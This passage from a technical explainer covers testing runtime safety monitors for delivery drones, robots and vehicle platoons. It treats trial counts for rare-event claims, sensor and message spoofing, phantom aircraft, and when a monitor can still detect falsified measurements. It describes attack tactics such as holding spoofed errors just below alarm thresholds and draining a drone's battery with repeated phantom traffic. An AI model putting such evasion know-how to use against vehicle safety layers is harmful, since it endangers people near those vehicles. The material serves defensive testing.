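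The NASA and ARGUS designs both have such connections. NASA's research system runs on its own computers, but it gets the aircraft's position from the autopilot and carries out every contingency through it. If the autopilot can no longer control the aircraft, an order to land has no effect. Ancel, Moore and colleagues say that a full version would need an independent, highly assured controller. ARGUS uses a separate network to interpret the surroundings, but both it and the driving systems rely on camera images, so glare could blind both.

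The shared cause can also lie outside the vehicle. NASA's full technical report on the project (2024) warns that radio interference can make an autopilot change mode unexpectedly and deprive the remote operator of information when intervention is most needed. Cutting the operator's link on one flight and disturbing the autopilot on another would not test this combination. Testers should therefore list everything that the monitor, backup and primary share, including power, clocks, sensors, data connections and radio bands, and inject faults there first.

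### How many trials a rare-event claim needs

The earlier calculation for failure-free flight hours has a counterpart for separate trials. To support a failure rate below p with 95% confidence, testers need n independent trials without a failure, where

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 trials. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4,740 in total to support the same claim.

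| Failure-free trials | Failure rate they support, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Below 26% |
| 54 | Below 5.4% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |

The ten passed test cases in the FAA-funded project would thus support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%, even if they had been random trials of the same kind. Each case tested a different failure, so each failure was tested only once.

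The formula also requires trials that represent real use. Running the same head-on encounter 3,000 times with slightly different wind gives almost no information about aircraft that approach from the side. A random sample also does not represent an adversary, who would pick the worst case. Testing varied situations takes time as well. Wang and colleagues needed at least five days to test one driving system on 240 routes, so 3,000 routes would have taken about two months on the same equipment.

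Fault injection makes it practical to support a much stronger claim when faults are rare. If 1 flight in 1,000 has a fault and the layer mishandles fewer than 1 fault in 1,000, then fewer than 1 flight in a million has a mishandled fault. Supporting that figure would take about three million failure-free ordinary flights but only about 3,000 failure-free fault injection trials, provided that the team knows the natural fault rate and the injected faults resemble natural ones.

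Those 3,000 trials don't cover fault-free flights, on which the layer can still do harm by taking over needlessly. If needless takeovers caused an accident on 1 fault-free flight in 100,000, they would cause about ten times as many accidents as the mishandled faults. The team would need about 300,000 fault-free flights without such an accident to rule out a rate that high.

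## Testing against malicious inputs

Fault injection can support a claim about failure rates because faults occur at some natural rate. Attacks have no natural rate, since an attacker chooses when they happen and what they contain.

An attacker who controls a sensor's reading can keep errors just below the alarm threshold. In the earlier residual test, a fault that shifts the average to 3 m crosses the 3 m threshold at about half of all checks, so it goes undetected for ten checks in a row only about once in 1,000 times. An attacker can hold the residual at 2.9 m for the whole flight and never trigger the alarm. An attacker can also make errors coincide. Two independent sensors that each fail on 1 flight in 1,000 fail together on 1 in a million, but a single forged signal that reaches both can falsify them at once.

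Adversaries can also choose to do damage slowly. *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* gives the example of Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet could have wrecked the centrifuges outright, but it damaged them slowly by altering their rotor speeds for as little as 30 minutes a month.

Attackers can target the safety layer itself. It overrides the planner when its inputs indicate danger, so false data can make a healthy vehicle brake, turn or land.

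### What an adversary can reach

| Target | Effect on the vehicle's information | Example on the delivery flight |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The vehicle's own state or surroundings look different from reality | The drone's estimated position is 150 m out |
| Messages from other vehicles | Real traffic appears in the wrong place, or traffic appears that does not exist | The drone avoids a phantom aircraft |
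| Commands | The order that arrives differs from the order someone gave | The drone receives a false destination |
| Monitor | The verdict, or the limit behind it, is wrong | The monitor enforces 5 m of separation instead of 50 m |

Runtime assurance works best against false commands that enter upstream of the safety layer, because that layer already checks every planner command. It offers no protection against a false command inserted between the safety layer and the motors. A corrupted monitor is just as serious, but most of the studies below assume that the monitor is intact. *RobResilience*, for example, assumes that the attacker cannot alter the intrusion detector or the component that assesses resilience.

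When sensor data or messages are false, the safety layer works as designed but on wrong information. For small drones, the two kinds of attack overlap. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, note that each drone broadcasts a position from its own satellite receiver. Interference over an area can therefore corrupt both a drone's own position data and the positions it receives from all its neighbours. The danger arises when interference shifts two drones' reported positions differently, because the calculated distance between them is then wrong. That distance stays correct if both positions shift by the same amount in the same direction.

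### A false position and a phantom aircraft

Suppose the oncoming drone appears 150 m further away than it is. The delivery drone still starts to avoid it at a reported distance of 381 m, with the same 2-second delay and sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² as before.

1. When avoidance starts, the true distance is 231 m.
2. During the delay the gap closes by 60 m, to 171 m.
3. The drones draw level 5.7 seconds later, when the delivery drone has moved about 32 m sideways.
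4. They are closest just before that, at about 30 m.

If the ordinary 20 m position error also reduces the separation, the drones could pass about 10 m apart. The flight log would still show them passing more than 50 m apart, because it contains the same false position. Testers therefore need a separate record of both drones' true positions.

In the other attack, a message reports an aircraft that does not exist, and the delivery drone takes a 90-second detour to avoid it. As in the earlier example, the detour uses 15 Wh, which makes the delivery unachievable, so the drone diverts to the alternate pad. The safety layer keeps its separation from everything throughout, so a test that counted only separation violations would find no failure. The attack shows up only if the test also records whether the drone completed its delivery.

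Repeated phantom aircraft could create a safety problem as well as a lost delivery. After the first detour, the drone has 115 Wh and needs 53 Wh to reach the alternate pad. Four more detours would leave it with 55 Wh. It would still make a fifth, cutting into its landing reserve, because the earlier ranking puts separation above the reserve. That ranking is right for real aircraft, but it also means that false ones can drain the battery.

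### When a monitor can tell safe from unsafe

The safety argument for a Simplex switch assumes that the monitor knows the vehicle's true state. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out when a monitor can still evaluate its switching condition after an adversary falsifies some of its measurements.

If one distance sensor reads 381 m, another reads 231 m and either could be false, the monitor cannot tell which is right. With a third sensor, if only one of the three is false, the other two agree and the monitor can identify the false one. If an adversary may control q sensors, the monitor needs at least 2q + 1 sensors in total. The adversary can defeat the monitor without making every sensor agree on a false value, as long as the readings have two explanations that each require no more than q sensors to be false.

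Al-Eryani generalises this to systems in which each measurement reveals only part of the state. The condition is that the monitor can lose any 2q measurement channels and still work out the safety-relevant quantity from the rest over time. The proof covers monitors that switch only once the system has left its normal region. Without measurement noise, such a monitor can guarantee safety against every attack on q channels if and only if the condition holds. If the condition fails, the adversary can create an unsafe run with exactly the same readings as a safe one, and more computing power doesn't help the monitor. Creating this run requires the untrusted controller to be able to steer the system in the hidden direction, which it could not do in 5 of 14 configurations with different actuators.

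The test system was a simulated mobile phone network with six cells in a ring, where the safety requirement was to avoid overload. The monitor had six measurements derived from handsets, which an adversary might control, and two trusted counters inside the base stations. It could tolerate one false channel. Al-Eryani found two ways to raise that number:

- **Monitor less.** If the requirement covered only the total load, the monitor could tolerate three false channels. For a single cell it could tolerate two, but for three cells there was no gain.
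- **Trust more.** With a third trusted counter, the monitor could work out the whole state from trusted data, so all six handset measurements could be false at once.

Al-Eryani then ran one attack against five monitors, with overload defined as a value above 1:

| Monitor's rule | Highest load | Backup takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the explanation the adversary prefers | 52.9 | Never |
| Use an ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.77 | Step 14 |
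| Switch whenever the explanations disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switch when any possible explanation is past the trigger | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| The same rule, without updating the estimate to the present | 18.5 | Step 18 |

Al-Eryani recommends the fourth rule. It cannot overlook a real danger if the adversary controls no more channels than the designers assumed and the noise stays within its bound. But the adversary can still force the backup to take over, much as the phantom aircraft forces a detour. The least-squares monitor also survived the attack, but one attack is little evidence of how it would do against others.

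With noise, the fourth rule stays safe but may switch too often. To avoid needless takeovers, the system needs

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

where v is the largest noise, τ is the trigger and τ₀ is the level up to which the primary controller should run freely. The margin γ measures how clearly the safety-relevant quantity shows up in the remaining channels after the worst possible loss of 2q channels. In the test network γ was 0.913 and τ − τ₀ was 0.1, so the noise had to stay below about 0.046.

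Small modelling errors can make a system appear to tolerate more false channels than it does. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples, an error of 0.14% raised the calculated number from one to three, while γ changed by about 1%. A claim that a vehicle tolerates three false sensors therefore means little unless the margin is also reported.

Another test covered monitors that rely only on messages, using five software agents that scored one another on how well their reports matched. During the attack, the lowest trust score was 0.48, even as the network went far past its limit. The same method cut an agent's score to 0.02 when that agent was simply wrong. In the attack, each agent correctly reported the false data it received, so their agreement did not show that they were right. Neighbouring drones that confirm one another's traffic reports would have the same weakness.

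An adversary can also cause harm without falsifying anything, such as by flying a real drone at the delivery drone. In Al-Eryani's equivalent test, devices created extra genuine demand. The network stayed safe with 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5. The monitor had correct data throughout, but the backup could not handle the extra demand from 5. These figures come from a simplified network and do not apply to vehicles, but the argument about indistinguishable readings does.

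### Separation when positions are false

Learned controllers that keep drones apart usually train on exact positions. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested two ways of protecting such a controller without retraining it. Each simulated run had about 65 delivery drones on crossing and merging routes. The controller could only slow a drone, hold its speed or speed it up. An adversary could shift each reported position by up to 60 m along each axis and each reported speed by up to 2 m/s, and it chose the shifts that best hid a conflict.

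Both methods first find the most dangerous traffic picture that fits the data, by moving each pair of aircraft towards each other. One method then checks the controller's command against that picture with a control barrier function and changes the command if necessary. The other gives the picture to the controller and uses its command unchanged.

Correcting the data reduced near misses (passes within 100 m) from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, averaged over all levels of degradation. Filtering the commands made no measurable difference. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the barrier function, which looks one second ahead and so interrupts manoeuvres that the controller has learned to spread over many seconds. Their hand-designed barrier function had only three speed commands available, so the result doesn't show that command filters fail in general.

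The successful method also relies on the learned controller to respond sensibly, and runtime assurance is meant to avoid that reliance. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that the method has no safety guarantee of its own. It would fit best as an improvement to the primary controller, with an independent safety layer underneath.

When the data were accurate, pessimism raised near misses from about 2 to 8 per 100 runs, though chance could explain part of such a small difference. The published formula may also contribute. At the setting that worked best, it shifts a pair of aircraft 84 m closer along each axis, even if they are less than 84 m apart on that axis. Two aircraft 10 m apart on an axis would then appear to have swapped sides and be 74 m apart.

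The delivery drone could use the same idea by treating every aircraft as 84 m closer than reported. With the 150 m falsification, it would start to turn at a true distance of 315 m and pass the other drone at about 64 m, which meets the requirement. With accurate data, it would turn 2.8 seconds earlier than necessary. But a 150 m error is outside the range Zongo and Wei tested. They also assumed correct headings, and note that a false heading could make a head-on encounter look like a crossing.

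In March 2026, Zongo and colleagues tried to make a controller resistant to false data by including such data in its training. In each second of a simulated flight, the controller received false data with probability R. An ordinary controller had almost no near misses up to R = 25%, and the one trained on false data had almost none up to 35%. At 95%, the ordinary controller had about 18 near misses per run and the other had about 5. With accurate data, they performed about equally well.

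These figures are not comparable with those of Zongo and Wei because the adversaries behaved differently. In the training study, the adversary chose the picture that was worst according to the controller's own value estimate. Such a picture may exaggerate the danger and only make a drone slow down, whereas Zongo and Wei's adversary made the danger look smaller.

The false pictures in the training study were also independent from one second to the next. At R = 35%, the chance of ten false pictures in a row is about 1 in 36,000, so the controller soon gets an accurate one. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may instead move the reported position slowly and consistently. They expect their training to help less as attacks become more persistent.

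### Robots with compromised devices

*A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* covers attacks on any of a robot's devices, not only falsified positions. It rates each device as unnecessary, important or required for each task and for keeping the robot intact. An intrusion detector estimates the probability that an adversary has compromised each device. In the worked example, the threshold for counting a device as compromised is 0.4 for required devices and 0.8 for others.

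The robot is resilient if

(δ = 1 and γ = 1) or μ = 1

Here δ = 1 means that no required device is compromised, and γ = 1 means that performance is still acceptable (this γ is unrelated to Al-Eryani's margin). μ = 1 means that the robot can restore both conditions by isolating or replacing some of the compromised devices.

*RobResilience* put these rules into a program and ran it on a simulated PR2, a wheeled service robot with two arms. Performance fell exponentially with the number of compromised devices, at rates that varied between scenarios. In several of them, the published settings made the loss of a required device reduce performance slightly less than the loss of any other device. These are six of its eight scenarios:

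| Attack | Performance | Minimum | Repair available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms, small effect | 0.93 | 0.72 | Not needed | Finished |
| Both arms, large effect | 0.67 | 0.72 | No | Halted |
| Both arms, large effect | 0.67, then 0.81 | 0.72 | Yes | Finished |
| Left wheels (required) | 0.86 | 0.80 | No | Halted |
| Left wheels and one arm | 0.70 | 0.80 | No | Halted |
| Left wheels and one arm | 0.70, then above 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes | Finished |

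In the fourth scenario, the robot halted under the rule described earlier, although its performance was acceptable. The last repair added 1.8 seconds to the task.

The results of the other two scenarios are unclear. The paper describes their loss of performance as tolerable, but its published settings give a performance of 0.67, below the minimum of 0.99. For one of them, the results table lists a halt, but the text describes a completed task.

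The test shows that the program mostly follows its definitions, but it is weak evidence of how the program would handle real attacks. The researchers imposed each attack's effect directly, such as stopping the wheels. Every repair worked, and they set the detection thresholds to zero so that the detector caught everything. With realistic thresholds, the program would have a serious flaw, because it decides only once per attack whether the detector catches it, by comparing a random number between 0 and 1 with the threshold. With the framework's example thresholds, it would miss 40% of attacks on required devices and 80% of attacks on other devices, and would keep missing them for as long as they lasted.

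An adversary can also exploit the lower threshold for required devices. Anyone who can make the detector flag the wheels as suspect can halt the robot without touching them, unless a repair is available.

### The cost of ignoring a suspect vehicle

Once a monitor flags another vehicle's messages as suspect, the simplest response is to ignore them. Research on platoons, in which vehicles follow one another closely and share data, gives an idea of the drawbacks. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti, 2024) presents a controller that uses each vehicle's own sensors and the acceleration reported by the vehicle ahead.

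In a test with four small robot cars, the target gap was 50 cm and the leader kept changing speed. Without messages, the standard deviation of the first follower's gap rose from 6 to 9 cm, and its smallest gap fell from 30 to 25 cm. For the other two followers, the standard deviation rose from 4 to 6 cm. The cars followed less smoothly, but none collided.

The controller also protects the vehicle before an attack is detected, because it limits how much a message can change the command. Lyons and colleagues simulated 11 vehicles travelling at 90 km/h, 6 m apart, and sent each one false acceleration values for 100 seconds with attack detection switched off. The leader then braked as hard as it could. There were no collisions in 3,000 runs, although the attack could still make the gaps vary from about 4 to 8 m.

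An older attack-resistant method also avoided every collision during the attacks, but its safety score in the final braking afterward was 0%. If the test had ended with the attack, the two methods would have appeared equally safe.

In a further experiment, a robot car detected false messages from the leader within a few seconds and stopped using them. The three followers then overtook the leader, so that no car was left behind it relying on its messages. Overtaking requires a free lane and a suspect vehicle that still cooperates. Even in sensor-only mode, the robots took the speed of the car ahead from its messages, and the attack falsified only the acceleration.

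*Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (Huisman, Murguia and colleagues, 2025) describes a vehicle-following controller designed to avoid the loss of performance. The following vehicle runs four versions of the controller at once, each with a separate data source. Two use the measured acceleration of the vehicle ahead, and two use its commanded acceleration. Without an attack, all four give the same command. If one version's command differs from the others, the vehicle ignores that version and later resets it from an unaffected one. In a two-vehicle simulation, the following vehicle kept driving normally while the attack moved among all four sources.

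The method allows for one false acceleration source among the four. It also needs three independent measurements of distance and three of the follower's own speed. All four acceleration sources come by radio from the vehicle ahead, so an adversary who controls that vehicle can falsify them consistently, and comparing them won't reveal the attack. Huisman and colleagues also left out sensor noise, which they say could cause rapid switching between versions.

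Vehicles in a platoon can ignore messages because each can measure the gap for itself. If the delivery drone gets its traffic data only from broadcasts, ignoring a suspect broadcast could remove a phantom aircraft, but it could equally remove a real one.

### How far independent sensors help

Bansal and colleagues note that copies of a component can share faults, and that using different sensing methods makes this less likely. Against an adversary, two sensors are independent only if the same attack can't reach both. For example, two satellite receivers from different manufacturers may fail independently but still accept the same forged signal.

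To detect the attack, a sensor also has to measure the quantity that the adversary has changed. In the head-on encounter, the false position is 150 m farther along the same line of sight, so a camera would miss the error because it measures distance poorly. Radar or lidar with enough range would detect it.

A camera is more useful against a phantom, but an empty image doesn't prove that the sky is empty. Suppose a camera detects 95% of real aircraft at the relevant distance, and 1 in 100 reported aircraft is a phantom. In 10,000 reports:

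- 100 aircraft are phantoms, and the camera finds none of them.
- 9,900 aircraft are real, and the camera misses 495 of them.

A drone that ignored every aircraft its camera could not confirm would avoid 100 needless detours but also ignore 495 real aircraft. It has 7 seconds before it must turn, so it would do better to look again in that time and then choose a detour of less than 60 seconds, which would still allow it to make the delivery.

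Motion sensors are hard to falsify from a distance, but they drift. With the accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² used earlier, the drone's calculated position could be wrong by 150 m after 173 seconds. If an attack shifts the satellite-derived position no faster than that, the monitor can't distinguish it from ordinary drift. The monitor can therefore use a motion sensor to detect sudden changes, which limits how quickly an attack can grow unnoticed.

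### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Most of the attacks in these experiments followed a fixed rule or script:

| Study | Attack in the test | What the attacker did not try |
|---|---|---|
| Zongo and colleagues | Unrelated false data each second | Keeping up one consistent false picture |
| Zongo and Wei | Making traffic look further away | Making traffic look closer, which would add to the filter's own pessimism |
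| *RobResilience* | Disabling or slowing chosen devices | Evading the detector or provoking it |
| Lyons and colleagues | Constant, wave-shaped and random accelerations | Adjusting the signal to the vehicles' reactions |
| Huisman and colleagues | A set sequence of false sources | Falsifying several acceleration sources at once |

TRACER's six scripted attacks on cruise control have the same limitation.

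The gap matters less for some of these designs because their safety case does not depend on the test. Lyons and colleagues calculated the worst result that any false acceleration could produce, so their argument also covers an attacker who reacts to the vehicles. It still assumes reliable sensors and an accurate model of the vehicle. Al-Eryani's theorem covers every signal on a fixed set of channels, but Al-Eryani reports that an adversary who keeps changing channels can defeat some systems that withstand attacks on a fixed set. The learned separation controllers have no comparable guarantee against collisions, so a weak attacker in the test leaves a larger gap in the evidence. In the training study, a frozen copy of the original controller made the adversary's choices, so the adversary never learned the new controller's weaknesses.

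Searching for the most damaging attack is more informative than trying a long list of random ones. Suppose a phantom defeats the drone only if it appears at one of every 1,000 moments. A test of 300 random moments has a 74% chance of missing the problem, while an attacker who tries 3,000 in a simulator has a 95% chance of finding it. Testers should therefore give a search program the monitor's design and thresholds and have it look for the worst result.

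Tests should also vary how much the attacker knows, because a poorly informed attacker can make a detector look better than it is. In Al-Eryani's simulations, an attacker whose model of the network was wrong by 1% was detected in 92% of trials. When the error was 0.5%, the detection rate fell to 76%.

Testers should report the smallest attack that succeeds, because a success rate depends on which attacks they chose. In the delivery drone's head-on encounter, the largest false distance that still leaves 50 m of separation is about 98 m, by the calculation above. If the ordinary 20 m position error also reduces the separation, the limit falls to about 52 m.
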